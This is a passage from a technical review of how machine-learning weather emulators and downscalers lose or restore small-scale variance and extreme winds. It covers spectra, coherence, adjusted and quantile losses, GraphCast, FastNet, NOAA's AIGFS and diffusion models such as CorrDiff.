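The globe has no edges, but a flat map distorts it, so testers use spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. There are 2k + 1 patterns for each wavenumber k. If a(k, m) is the coefficient of each pattern, the power is

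P_k = Σ_m |a(k, m)|², with m running from −k to k

and the wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by k. Conventions differ between papers. *Probabilistic Transformers* labels its axis with 180°/k, which is half a wavelength, so wavenumber 100 appears at 1.8°, or about 200 km. Subich and colleagues give the same wave a length of 400 km.

The result can depend on the reference dataset. Chalumeau and colleagues computed global spectra of 10-metre wind speed for their cyclone forecasts and found that ECMWF's operational analysis has much more power at the smallest scales than ERA5. FourCastNet 3 matched ERA5 at all scales, while the physics ensemble had far more short-wave power than ERA5, even after 12 hours. The physics model runs on a finer grid than ERA5, so this excess does not mean that its forecasts were noisy.

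In the 2025 forecasts, the emulator FGN had more small-scale power than even the operational analysis, yet its peak cyclone winds were too weak. Eyewalls cover so little of the planet that they have little effect on a global spectrum, so a tester should compute the spectrum in a box around each storm.

### Effective resolution

The effective resolution is the shortest wavelength at which a model still has a realistic amount of variance. To find it, the tester looks for the first point, going from long waves to short ones, where the ratio drops below a stated cut-off. Subich and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.75, which means 25 per cent of the power is missing, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached that cut-off at wavenumber 32, a wavelength of about 1,250 km, although the model's cells are only about 28 km wide. This figure combines all the model's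 variables, so the value for surface wind alone may differ.

*SwAIther-Precip* and *PhysMetrics.Weather* put the cut-off at 50 per cent. *PhysMetrics.Weather* also requires the ratio to stay below the cut-off for five wavenumbers in a row, so that one noisy value cannot decide the result. The downscaler from the earlier example misplaces waves by 10 km and shrinks them to minimise squared error. Its power ratio at wavelength L is cos²(2π · 10/L), with L in kilometres. This falls to 0.75 at 120 km and to 0.5 at 80 km, so the model's effective resolution is 120 km with a 75 per cent cut-off and 80 km with a 50 per cent cut-off.

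A wave needs at least two grid cells, so a 3 km model cannot represent anything shorter than 6 km. Physics models cannot accurately represent waves even that short, because they approximate gradients across several cells, damp the shortest waves to keep the calculation stable and only estimate the effect of turbulence. *SwAIther-Precip* gives their typical effective resolution as four to eight grid spacings, or 12 to 24 km for a 3 km model. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of global forecasting systems, likewise finds that the spectra of physics forecasts tail off near this limit. A downscaler trained on such a model's output learns from fields that already lack short waves, so a ratio of 1 at 6 km only means that it matches a reference that is itself too smooth.

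A network trained on squared error then loses more variance, for the reasons given earlier. In *MAUSAM* (2025), a test of global emulators during the South Asian monsoon, most models had too little power at wavelengths shorter than roughly 300 to 400 km. GenCast, a diffusion model, closely matched ERA5.

An effective resolution based on missing power doesn't work when a model has too much power, because noise can raise the ratio of model to reference power back to 1. Subich and colleagues report 160 km for their retrained GraphCast as the wavelength below which it has excess variance, which is a different quantity from the original model's 1,250 km.

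### Coherence

Coherence, the correlation between forecast X and reference Y at one wavelength, separates D from the truth. Subich and colleagues compute it as

C_k = Σ_m Re[ a_X(k, m) · a_Y*(k, m) ] / √( P_k(X) P_k(Y) )

where Re takes the real part and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. The product is large and positive when the crests of the two waves coincide and negative when crests meet troughs. On a limited area, the sum runs over the Fourier waves in one wavelength group.

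D's coherence with the truth is 0.31 at wavelengths of 10 and 2.5 cells, and −0.81 at 5 and 3.3 cells. One case is a poor guide because the row has only one wave of each length. Averaged over the four possible positions of the band, S has a coherence of 0.25 at every wavelength, and a randomly drawn member of ensemble E has 0.06.

Even a perfect model's single ensemble member is less coherent with the truth than the conditional mean is, because the member's unpredictable detail is uncorrelated with the truth's. If the predictable part of the field has power P_μ at a given scale and the full field has power P, a perfect member has a coherence of P_μ/P and the conditional mean has √(P_μ/P). Ranking models by the coherence of single fields would therefore favour the smooth model, just as RMSE does. It is fairer to measure variance on single members and coherence on the ensemble mean.

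Many studies use a squared version of coherence, between 0 and 1, which leaves out the direction of any shift. *DySCo* applies it over time, to check that its corrected fields still follow the climate model's own sequence of weather:

γ² = |S_xy|² / (S_xx S_yy)

S_xx and S_yy are the power spectra of the two series and S_xy is their cross-spectrum, all averaged over many segments. Without the averaging, γ² is always 1. If a model shifted every band by exactly two cells, γ² would also be 1 at every wavelength, but the error would show up in C_k. *Site-scale, Multi-resolution WRF Wind Modeling with Observational Nudging for Methane Emission Monitoring* (2026), which compares modelled and measured wind over time, warns that high coherence between them can coexist with a time lag or the wrong amplitude.

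### The right spectrum without the storm

A model can keep the right variance at every scale and still lose the extreme winds. For example, a row of 1,000 cells with a wind of 10 m/s everywhere except in a two-cell band at 30 m/s has a variance of 0.8 m²/s². Shifting each of the row's Fourier waves by a random amount, without changing its height, leaves the spectrum unchanged, so the ratio is 1 at every wavelength. But the crests no longer line up to form the band. The winds scatter around 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.9 m/s, and the strongest is about 13 m/s.

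Coherence does not help much here, because a real storm in the wrong place would also have low coherence. The distribution of wind speeds is more useful, since it shows that no cell comes near 30 m/s. The spectrum and the tail test are therefore both needed.

Random noise can even improve a score. In *Quantile Regression, Variational Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Tian, Charantonis and colleagues estimated weekly winds over Europe from the large-scale flow. One of their networks added noise to each grid cell independently, and its spectrum had too little power at long wavelengths and too much at short ones. But in forecasts three weeks ahead, its CRPS skill score rose from 0.04 to 0.06 as the team included finer spatial patterns, because the noise widened an ensemble that was too narrow. The diffusion model in the same study had close to the right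 power at every wavelength. *Assessing Diffusion and Rectified Flow Models for Multivariate Statistical Climate Downscaling* (2026) also attributes false short-wavelength variability in rain fields to sampling each pixel separately.

Divergence and vorticity are a stricter test of wind. Divergence measures how fast the air spreads out or converges, and vorticity how fast it rotates locally. Both are calculated from differences between neighbouring cells. Taking these differences multiplies the power of each wave by the square of its wavenumber, which magnifies any shortage of short waves. Divergence and vorticity also depend on how the waves in the eastward wind u line up with those in the northward wind v, which the separate spectra of u and v do not show. Saccardi and colleagues found that their downscalers' spectra of u, v and kinetic energy closely followed the reference over central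 Europe, but the spectra of divergence and vorticity were clearly off, even at long wavelengths.

*Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) measures the same quantities in a kilometre-scale downscaler. In the output of its regression stage, divergence had 43 per cent of the reference's typical magnitude and vorticity had 70 per cent. In one generated member, these rose to 54 and 79 per cent. Convergence and rotation are strong in a cyclone's eyewall, so a model with shortfalls this large may represent cyclones poorly, although the study does not test these quantities in cyclones.

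Comparing gradients point by point tests whether features are in the right place, but it also brings back the double penalty. *Beyond Pointwise Error* (2026) scores five downscaling methods relative to the best one. A U-Net (a common type of image network) had the best gradient score for the eastward wind but only 0.75 on the spectrum. The method with the best spectrum scored 0.63 on gradients.

A forecast emulator can produce a realistic spectrum at each moment and still get the physics between moments wrong. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that FourCastNet 3, GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS have realistic amounts of kinetic energy at each scale but do not reproduce how the atmosphere passes energy between scales.

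### MERRA-Flow: adding the missing variance afterwards

*MERRA-Flow* (Fahad, Breen and colleagues, 2026) presents a NASA downscaler that refines a 25 km global analysis to 3 km over the contiguous United States. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that turns noise into a weather field along nearly straight paths. For wind, it generates a correction to a regression network's output. The reference is a physics simulation that follows the same large-scale weather. The test covers 815 hours in February and March 2026, with 16 ensemble members for each hour.

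At wavelengths from 6 to 54 km, single members had 88 per cent of the reference's power in wind speed, while the interpolated input had about 1 per cent or less. The members therefore pass the 25 per cent cut-off on average across this band. For rain, they had about half the reference's power at all scales, so the spectrum had the right shape but was too low, like S's, which is at a sixteenth of the right level. The 99.9th percentile of hourly rain was correspondingly low, at 5.1 mm against 7.6 mm in the reference. The study gives no such percentiles for wind, so the 88 per cent doesn't show whether the model reproduces the strongest winds.

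The members reproduced sharp edges less well than their spectra suggest. Their temperature fronts were 29.6 km wide, against 9.5 km in the reference, even though the members had 67 per cent of the reference's short-wave power in temperature. A front, like a narrow band of wind, is sharp only when waves of many lengths line up. During a winter storm off New England on 23 February 2026, the members put the main band of strong wind in the right place, but the narrowest streaks were softer than in the reference.

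The team then tried to correct the spectrum directly. After the model generates a member, an optional step raises the amplitude of waves shorter than 40 km towards the average spectrum of the training data, by a factor of at most 1.3. In a development test, this narrowed the temperature fronts only slightly, from 29.8 km to 27.3 km. Mean wind speed went from 0.23 to 0.26 m/s too high. The RMSE of the ensemble mean rose by 2 per cent for wind speed and 6.5 per cent for surface pressure.

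Fahad and colleagues describe the larger errors as a consequence of adding variance where the input does not determine its position. The step strengthens misplaced waves as much as well-placed ones. The wind bias is probably higher because stronger waves raise the average speed, just as smoothing lowers it, while leaving the averages of u and v unchanged. For example, a steady 5 m/s wind with sideways fluctuations of 1 m/s has an average speed of 5.1 m/s. The step may also do little for storms, since its target is an average over all weather and short waves are likely to be stronger than average on a stormy day.

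### Vernier: detail copied from the land surface

*Vernier* (Shah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a downscaler can add plausible-looking variance that comes from the wrong source. The system, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), refines 3 km forecasts from the American HRRR model to 100 m. Nobody has a 100 m reference for the whole country, so the team trained the network only on weather stations, which cover about 0.02 per cent of the cells in a typical map. The network learns a correction to a simple physical estimate of how the terrain changes the wind. One of its inputs is an embedding, a list of numbers for each cell that summarises a year of satellite images of the land surface.

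The station loss does not penalise false detail between stations. Without a further constraint, the outlines of farm fields appeared in the wind maps, and the predicted wind had more power than the physical estimate at wavelengths between 200 m and 3.2 km. A successful downscaler should also add power, so the spectrum alone could not show whether the detail was real. The team therefore looked at flat areas, where terrain explains little. After they subtracted the physical estimate from the predicted wind, a linear function of the embedding could reproduce 71 per cent of the remaining 200–800 m detail.

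They then added a training penalty for any short-wavelength band in which the predicted wind's power exceeded a set multiple of the physical estimate's. Across nine versions of the penalty, the share fell to between 30 and 42 per cent. In the version they chose, the mean absolute error of wind speed at stations rose from 0.836 to 0.853 m/s. Some of the copied detail may be real, because rough surfaces slow the wind, and removing the embedding altogether raised the error by 0.18 m/s. The physical estimate is also an uncertain reference at wavelengths below about 250 m, where it has almost no power, so the team extrapolated its spectrum from longer wavelengths.

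Spectra of single members gave a clearer result for two competing ensembles trained on the same stations, CorrDiff and a network called ConvCNP. Their members were speckled, and their spectra levelled off at short wavelengths, as those of random noise do. The average of ConvCNP's members looked sharp and coherent, so a spectrum of the ensemble mean would not have shown the problem.

Shah and colleagues checked placement without a gridded reference by correlating the predicted and observed differences in wind speed between pairs of stations up to 3 km apart. The correlation was 0.06 for interpolated HRRR forecasts and 0.50 for Vernier's single-forecast version. Much of that skill came from permanent contrasts, such as a sheltered site next to an exposed one. After they subtracted each pair's usual difference for the time of day, the correlations fell to 0.05 for HRRR and 0.23 for Vernier.

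The pair test is far more sensitive to fine detail than the mean absolute error is. Averaging the output of the version with the spectral penalty onto 3 km cells raised its mean absolute error only from 0.85 to 0.89 m/s, but lowered the pair correlation from 0.47 to 0.14. But most of the station hours have light winds, so anyone interested in storms would need to repeat the comparison for hours when the HRRR forecast is windy.

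## Losses that keep strong winds in a single forecast

Strengthening short waves after training, as Fahad and colleagues did, amplifies misplaced detail along with correct detail. Another approach is to change the training loss so that smoothing no longer lowers it. The network still produces one field per input and takes no more compute to run. The main evidence comes from GraphCast, FastNet and AIGFS, a system the US weather service runs daily. All three are global forecast emulators, so their results may not apply to downscalers.

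### The adjusted squared error

The formula given earlier for the squared error at each wavelength can be rearranged to separate two kinds of error:

MSE = Σ_k [ (√P_k(X) − √P_k(Y))² + 2 √(P_k(X) P_k(Y)) · (1 − C_k) ]

The squared difference is the amplitude term, which is zero when the forecast's waves are as strong as the true ones. The rest is the coherence term, which is zero when the forecast and true crests line up. But the coherence term also contains the forecast's own power, P_k(X), so a network that cannot predict where the crests belong can lower this term by weakening its waves. Doing so increases the amplitude term, but it reduces the total error until the ratio of forecast to true amplitude falls to C_k.

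Subich and colleagues changed one factor, replacing the square root in the coherence term with the larger of the two powers:

Adjusted loss = Σ_k [ (√P_k(X) − √P_k(Y))² + 2 max(P_k(X), P_k(Y)) · (1 − C_k) ]

If the forecast's waves are too weak, the larger power is the true one, which the network cannot change, so weakening the waves further leaves the coherence term the same and increases the amplitude term. Making the waves too strong increases both terms. The loss is therefore lowest at the true amplitude, however poor the coherence. The table shows this for a coherence of 0.6 and a true standard deviation of 1.

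| Forecast's standard deviation | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The adjusted loss has no weights to tune, and better placement still lowers it.

A forecast can have the right variance and still have the wrong peak, though. In the ten-cell example, the smooth forecast S has an adjusted loss of 132, while a random member of ensemble E averages 120. The adjusted loss therefore favors the random member, whereas squared error favors S, 60 to 120. But a third field has a lower adjusted loss than either, at 96. It multiplies S's departures from its mean of 14 m/s by four, which gives 18 m/s in cells 2 to 9 and −2 m/s (a light wind in the opposite direction) in the two end cells. Its variance is exactly right, but its strongest wind is 18 m/s instead of 30 m/s.

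More generally, if every plausible field has the same power at each wavelength, the field with the lowest adjusted loss is the conditional mean with its waves at each wavelength amplified to that power. This field has the same variance as the true field, but its crests may not line up into a narrow band of strong wind.

### Retraining GraphCast

Subich and colleagues started from a public version of GraphCast with 0.25° cells, which its developers had trained on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses. They continued the training with the adjusted loss on the operational analyses for 2016–2021, first over single six-hour steps and then over forecasts of up to three days. This took 26.2 GPU-days, while training a model of that size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They tested the resulting model on 2022.

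The paper reports that effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, though the first figure marks where the model lost power and the second where it had excess power. The retrained model also slightly smoothed intermediate wavelengths. A version retrained only on single steps was noisier, with excess power below about 450 km, and less coherent with the analysis. Retraining on the same schedule with ordinary squared error did not remove the smoothing, so the improvement came from the new loss rather than the extra training.

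The team compared cyclones in forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022 with best-track estimates. The original model's storms were too weak, and the error grew with lead time. The retrained model's storms were about as strong as those in the ECMWF analysis, and their positions were as accurate as the original model's. Cyclones in the analysis are also too weak, so the new loss removed the smoothing that GraphCast added but did not correct the weak cyclones in its training data.

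Surface winds showed the same pattern. The team compared the distribution of five-day forecasts with readings from North American weather stations. The original model's winds were too weak at every percentile, especially in summer, while the retrained model's distribution followed the analysis. In winter, the 98th percentile was about 11.5 m/s at the stations and 10 m/s in the analysis, both well below storm force. A model that matches the analysis is therefore still about 13 per cent too low at that percentile.

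For the ordinary error scores, the team built an ensemble from nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart but were valid at the same time. The CRPS improved for most variables and lead times, and the RMSE of the ensemble mean changed little. The improvement was smaller for wind than for other variables. The table shows the CRPS in m/s for the eastward wind at an altitude of about 1.5 km.

| GraphCast version | 2.5 days | 5 days | 7.5 days |
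|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.823 | 1.340 | 1.904 |
| Retrained on squared error | 0.819 | 1.335 | 1.886 |
| Retrained on absolute error | 0.811 | 1.313 | 1.859 |
| Retrained on the adjusted loss | 0.832 | 1.341 | 1.882 |

The adjusted loss was about 1 per cent worse than the original at 2.5 days and 1 per cent better at 7.5 days. Absolute error gave the best score at every lead time, but it still smoothed the finest scales.

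These scores do not measure how much restoring the full amplitude increases the error of a single forecast, but the formulas give the increase. At a coherence of r, the lowest possible RMSE rises by a factor of √(2/(1 + r)), an increase of about 3 per cent for r = 0.9 and 12 per cent for r = 0.6. The increase is therefore small where the weather is predictable and larger at short wavelengths.

### FastNet and the speed–direction loss

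Dunstan and colleagues first trained FastNet, their 1° emulator, on ERA5 data for 1980–2020 with a squared-error loss, then trained it further with the adjusted loss. In tests on 2022, RMSE rose by only a few per cent, and the model kept realistic power over a much wider range of wavelengths.

In forecasts of Hurricane Ian, the squared-error version greatly underestimated the peak wind about 1.5 km up. The adjusted version recovered more of the storm's structure at long lead times and came closer to the peak in ERA5, though neither version made the central pressure low enough. For all winds at that height above 30 m/s, the 99.5th percentile for the year, both versions' three-day forecasts tended to be too weak. The adjusted version forecast strong winds more often and sometimes overshot.

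The adjusted loss did not remove false detail that came from the network's design. Wind speeds calculated from the pressure field showed a honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal mesh. Dunstan and colleagues removed most of this pattern by also scoring the differences between neighbouring cells.

FastNet still predicts u and v, but its modified loss scores the wind speed s = √(u² + v²) and the direction, written as the pair (u/s, v/s). Speed has five times the weight of each direction component.

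In the earlier example, a 20 m/s wind was equally likely to come from the west or the south, and the best forecast under squared error was a south-westerly of 14.1 m/s. Under the speed–direction loss, the direction pair does not depend on speed, so lowering the speed does not reduce the penalty for a wrong direction, and the best forecast is a south-westerly of 20 m/s.

This change fixes only the averaging over directions. In the ten-cell row, where the wind has the same direction everywhere but the position of the band is uncertain, the best speed in cells 2 to 9 is still 15 m/s. That may be why the modified FastNet produced strong winds more often but still too few of the very strongest 10-metre winds. Its direction errors also grew at high speeds, because the weights favoured speed. When Dunstan and colleagues combined all these changes in FastNet 1.1, the RMSE was very similar to that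 of the squared-error version.

### NOAA's AIGFS

AIGFS is an emulator that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built by retraining GraphCast on the agency's own analyses. *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the work behind the first version. The team trained its models on squared error at each grid point. In tests on 2023, the models had about 10 per cent lower RMSE than the GFS, NOAA's global physics model, for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface ten days ahead.

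In real-time hurricane forecasts during 2024, the retrained models predicted storm tracks better than the GFS in the North Atlantic and slightly better in the north-western Pacific. But they predicted peak winds less accurately than the GFS, at all lead times in the Atlantic and up to day five in the Pacific. Tabas and colleagues say the squared-error loss is the most likely cause. The model trained only on forecasts of three days or more had larger errors in Atlantic peak winds than the one that started with six-hour steps. This fits the finding that smoothing increases with lead time, although the two models also differed in other ways.

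NOAA launched AIGFS 1.0 in December 2025. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that it uses about 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of the GFS and improves hurricane track forecasts most at five to six days ahead. They describe its intensity forecasts as "somewhat degraded". NOAA's hybrid ensemble, which combines 31 emulator members with 31 physics-model members, predicts tracks better than the physics ensemble but intensity worse.

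The agency's routine checks might not reveal this. Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *Development of Operational Verification Capability for the NOAA Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast* that version 1.0 predicted pressure patterns significantly better than the GFS and had a smaller temperature bias over the United States, but neither result concerns strong wind.

Version 1.1 of the AIGFS replaced the grid-point squared error with a loss that is computed on spherical harmonics and scores wind speed and direction instead of u and v. The new loss combines the two changes that FastNet's developers tested. NOAA also retrained the model on four years of its own analyses and revised the training on forecasts of up to 72 hours. The upgrade took effect with the 12 UTC forecast on 27 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligance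 Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

According to the notice, the three changes together improved forecasts of hurricane intensity and rain and reduced blurring at long lead times. It gives no verification figures, and NOAA introduced all three changes at once, so the notice doesn't show how much the loss contributed.

In an online change log, NOAA describes hurricane intensity as now comparable to that of the GFS and attributes the spherical-harmonic loss to version 1.0. This conflicts with the July notice and with the launch announcement, reproduced in ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, in which NOAA acknowledges that version 1.0 made intensity forecasts worse. The claim of comparable intensity therefore fits version 1.1 better.

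Matching the GFS is also a low standard. The GFS and ECMWF's global physics model had the least skilful hurricane intensity forecasts of 2025, according to the Miami television station Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A Google DeepMind model had the most skilful forecasts at most lead times, ahead of the official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center.

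*AIFS-TC* (2026) leaves the smooth wind field of ECMWF's emulator AIFS unchanged and trains separate models to correct each cyclone's peak wind and central pressure. Cases of rapid intensification get double weight in training. The correction improves the forecast of a storm's intensity but does not show where the strong winds are.

### Giving extremes more weight

A simpler method multiplies the squared error by a larger weight wherever the reference has an extreme value. If errors in the ten-cell example count ten times as much where the true wind is 30 m/s, the value that minimizes the loss in cells 2 to 9 rises from 15 to 25.4 m/s. The peak is much closer to the truth, but the band of strong wind is still four times too wide. The forecaster's dilemma therefore also applies to this training loss.

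Weighting the loss can also fail to restore the extremes in downscaled daily rain. *A Probabilistic U-Net Approach to Downscaling Climate Simulations* (Alipourhajiagha, Lemaire et al., 2025) compares four losses for the same network, trained to recover 12 km fields over eastern Canada from a grid 16 times coarser. One is a squared error weighted from 0.007 in dry cells to 1 at about 100 mm a day. The network trained with this loss still smoothed the rain and produced far too little heavy rain, yet it had the lowest mean absolute error of the four, 1.19 mm a day.

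A loss based on structural similarity, which compares local patterns and contrasts at several scales, matched the heavy rain much better, with a mean absolute error of 1.29. An almost fair version of the CRPS, which scores several fields drawn from the same network, matched the spectrum best but overshot the extremes. The choice of loss had little effect on the temperature distribution.

### Training on quantiles

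Quantile loss changes which part of the distribution the network predicts. For a chosen level τ and an error e = y − q, where y is the reference and q the forecast, the loss is

ρ(e) = max[ τe, (τ − 1)e ]

At τ = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median. At τ = 0.999, a forecast that is too low has 999 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so the best forecast is the value that the outcome exceeds only once in a thousand cases.

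Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling*, applied this to daily rain. Their network refines ERA5 from about 25 km to 4 km and has four outputs, for the 50th, 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. The baseline has the same core network but a single output, trained on absolute error with more weight on heavy rain. In Florida, the baseline overestimated average rainfall by 43 per cent, yet detected only 88 of the 2,111 cases above 200 mm a day, counting each grid cell on each day as one case.

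The 99.9th-percentile output had 1,598 hits. The table also gives the approximate number of false alarms, calculated from the hits, the SEDI and the 11.6 million test cases.

| Output | Hits | False alarms | Frequency bias | CSI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88 | 135 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 50th percentile | 14 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 95th percentile | 899 | 1,900 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
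| 99th percentile | 1,309 | 5,000 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1,598 | 17,000 | 8.8 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

About nine in ten warnings from the 99.9th-percentile output were false. It still had the highest SEDI of the five outputs, because over-forecasting can raise that score. The 95th-percentile output had the best CSI and the frequency bias closest to 1. An emergency planner might accept ten false alarms for each hit, but most users would not.

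A map of high quantiles also describes each cell separately, so it is not a weather field. In the ten-cell example, each of cells 2 to 9 has a one-in-four chance of strong wind, so the 95th percentile is 30 m/s in all of them. Each value is correct for its cell, but counting the 30 m/s cells would overstate the size of the storm fourfold.

For wind, the evidence comes mainly from models that correct probability forecasts. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) cites a test on 10-metre wind in the United Kingdom, in which training on the threshold-weighted CRPS improved forecasts of extreme wind but worsened those of moderate wind. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) finds the same trade-off for UK wind speeds, in models ranging from simple formulas to generative networks. Unlike weights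 that depend on the outcome, the threshold-weighted CRPS does not reward exaggerated forecasts, so a perfect model would face no trade-off. The trade-off probably arises because real models cannot fit the whole distribution equally well.

### Adding a spectral term

Developers can also keep the squared error and add a penalty for having the wrong power at each wavelength. The penalty needs a weight λ. If it is λ times the squared difference in amplitude, the best amplitude ratio becomes

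(r + λ) / (1 + λ)

For a coherence r of 0.6, this is 0.8 with λ = 1 and 0.9 with λ = 3. It reaches 1 only if λ is so large that the squared error hardly matters. With the adjusted loss, it reaches 1 without relying on a large λ.

A spectral penalty alone gives D the same score as the truth because their spectra are the same, so it must always be paired with a loss term that scores position. The penalty in Shah and colleagues' wind downscaler had the opposite purpose, to limit false detail.

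### From emulators to downscalers

Regression downscalers lose fine detail for the same reason emulators do. In *Kilometer-Scale AI Downscaling of Atlantic Hurricanes with Generative Ensembles*, the regression baseline had too little variance at fine scales, especially for rain. The adjusted loss should therefore restore variance in a downscaler too, but it is less certain to restore the strongest winds.

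Spherical harmonics require a global grid, but most downscalers cover only a region. Subich and colleagues suggest other ways of splitting a field by scale, such as wavelets, which are short, localised waves. They warn against applying the adjustment without splitting the field, because a network could then offset missing fine detail by exaggerating the broad features. A Fourier or cosine transform with the edge treatment described earlier would also separate the scales.

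The greater difficulty is that a downscaler has less information about short waves. An emulator receives the current fine-scale weather and advances it six hours, while a downscaler's input contains no waves shorter than two coarse cells. Where terrain does not determine the detail, the conditional mean may have only a tenth of the true amplitude. The adjusted loss would then push the model to amplify this faint pattern tenfold, whether or not its crests are in the right places.

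The loss also depends on the total power over the whole map, so minimising it can put the missing variance in the wrong region. Suppose half the map is mountains, where a downscaler can predict the short waves perfectly, and half is sea, where it cannot predict them at all. The true waves are equally strong in both halves. Minimising squared error gives the right waves over the mountains and none over the sea. The adjusted loss is lowest when the mountain waves are 41 per cent too strong and there are still none over the sea, where a cyclone would be.

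Computing the loss on tiles a few hundred kilometres wide would reduce this problem, and the coarse input already supplies most of the waves longer than a tile. A fair test would be to train two regression downscalers that differ only in their loss, then compare their spectra and wind-speed distributions separately over land, over sea and in boxes around storms.

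## What generative models restore and where they still fall short

The adjusted loss makes a single field vary as much as the truth, but that field cannot reliably place fine detail that the coarse input does not determine. A generative downscaler instead produces an ensemble of fields. Each member has full-strength detail in one plausible position, and more members place it in the likelier positions. Most current systems use diffusion. They restore much of the variance that a regression model loses, but their strongest winds are often still too weak, and their ensemble spread is rarely the right size.

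### How noise becomes a wind field

A diffusion downscaler starts with a smooth base prediction on the fine grid, either the interpolated coarse input or the output of a regression network. The diffusion model then generates the residual, the difference between the true fine field and the base.

In the ten-cell example, with the conditional mean S as the base, a band at cells 4–5 gives a residual of +15 m/s in those two cells, −5 m/s in the other cells from 2 to 9, and zero in cells 1 and 10. There are four possible residuals, one for each position of the band.

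In training, the developers take a true residual r, add random noise n with standard deviation σ to every cell, and train a network called the denoiser to recover r. The denoiser D also receives the coarse input x and the noise level, and it minimises the average of

‖D(r + n; σ, x) − r‖²

over many cases and noise levels. This is ordinary squared error, so the denoiser also learns a conditional mean. But it averages only over residuals that fit both the coarse input and the noisy field. The weaker the noise, the fewer of them fit.

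The table shows a perfect denoiser's output for the ten-cell row, with the base added back. The band is at cells 4–5, and the noise happens not to favour any position.

| Noise σ (m/s) | Probability that the band is at cells 4–5 | Wind in cells 4–5 (m/s) | Wind in the other cells from 2 to 9 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| 40 | 35% | 17.1 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 71% | 24.2 | 11.9 |
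| 10 | 99.9% | 30.0 | 10.0 |

With strong noise, the denoiser returns almost exactly S. With weak noise, it returns the sharp band.

To generate a new field, the sampler starts from pure noise z at a high level σ, with no true residual underneath. It runs the denoiser, then moves to a lower noise level σ′:

z′ = D + (σ′/σ)(z − D)

At first D is close to a residual of zero, so the field would be close to S. But any random noise resembles one of the four residuals slightly more than the others, and D shifts towards that one. The shift grows as the noise falls, until only one position is left. At the last step σ′ is zero, so z′ equals D, which is now a sharp band. The position depends on the starting noise, and each of the four comes up a quarter of the time.

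Sampling takes many steps because a single jump from the highest noise level to zero would return S. CorrDiff and HiROv2 use 18 steps, and ECMWF's downscaler uses 40. Weather fields have most of their variance at long wavelengths, so added noise hides the short waves first. The early sampling steps therefore settle the broad structure of the residual, and the later ones add fine detail.

The sample has the full variance of 64 because the randomly drawn residual adds back the 60 that S lacks. But the residual adds no information about where the band is.

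### CorrDiff over Taiwan

Mardani and colleagues first trained a diffusion model to generate the 2 km fields over Taiwan directly from ERA5. The model learned slowly and produced fields with incoherent structures. They suspected the target differed too much from the input, especially for radar reflectivity, which ERA5 does not contain, so they added the regression stage. The diffusion model receives the regression output along with the ERA5 input and generates only the residual, which is easier to learn because it varies less than the full field. This reduction in variance is larger in typhoons, where the regression stage accounts for more of the variance.

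The team trained on hourly fields from 2018 to 2020 and tested 32-member ensembles at 205 randomly chosen times in 2021. For the eastward 10-metre wind, the mean absolute error was 1.17 m/s for interpolated ERA5, 1.10 for the regression stage and 1.08 for the mean of the CorrDiff members. CorrDiff's CRPS was 0.86 m/s, and it scored better than the regression stage at all 205 times.

The diffusion stage also restored the kinetic energy that the regression stage had lost at wavelengths of 10 to 200 km, but the overall distribution of wind speeds was nearly the same as the regression network's. The lost energy was probably too small a part of the total to change a distribution that pools all weather. The sample of 205 times also contains few storms. If typhoons were near Taiwan on ten days of the year, about six of those times would include one. Mardani and colleagues call the agreement in the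 tails provisional for this reason.

Typhoon Haikui is a more direct test of extreme winds. CorrDiff's regression stage removed about half of the error in the storm's large-scale wind, but its output, like ERA5, had no closed ring of winds above 16 m/s. The highest wind was 27 m/s in ERA5, 40 m/s in CorrDiff and 50 m/s in the reference, so CorrDiff recovered 13 of the missing 23 m/s. The wind averaged around the storm's centre peaked at 22 m/s in ERA5, 33 m/s in CorrDiff and 45 m/s in the reference. Most of the improvement in this average came from the regression stage, while the diffusion stage produced the highest individual winds.

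CorrDiff's version of Haikui was also too wide, with the strongest winds 50 km from the centre, compared with 75 km in ERA5 and 25 km in the reference. One typhoon is weak evidence of a general fault, however, and across 600 typhoon times between 1980 and 2020, CorrDiff tended to shrink storms too much. Its diffusion stage also often did more of the strengthening than it had in Haikui.

### Ensembles that are too narrow

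CorrDiff's ensemble members are too similar to one another. Mardani and colleagues checked this with rank histograms, which count how often the reference value takes each rank when sorted among the members. With 32 members there are 33 possible ranks, so the reference should fall above or below all the members about 6 per cent of the time. For most variables, it did so much more often than that.

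The wind scores also suggest that CorrDiff's ensemble has too little spread. Its CRPS was only 20 per cent below the absolute error of the ensemble mean, whereas a well-calibrated ensemble would come close to the 29 per cent given earlier for normally distributed errors. A 20 per cent reduction corresponds to a spread only about 40 per cent of the right size.

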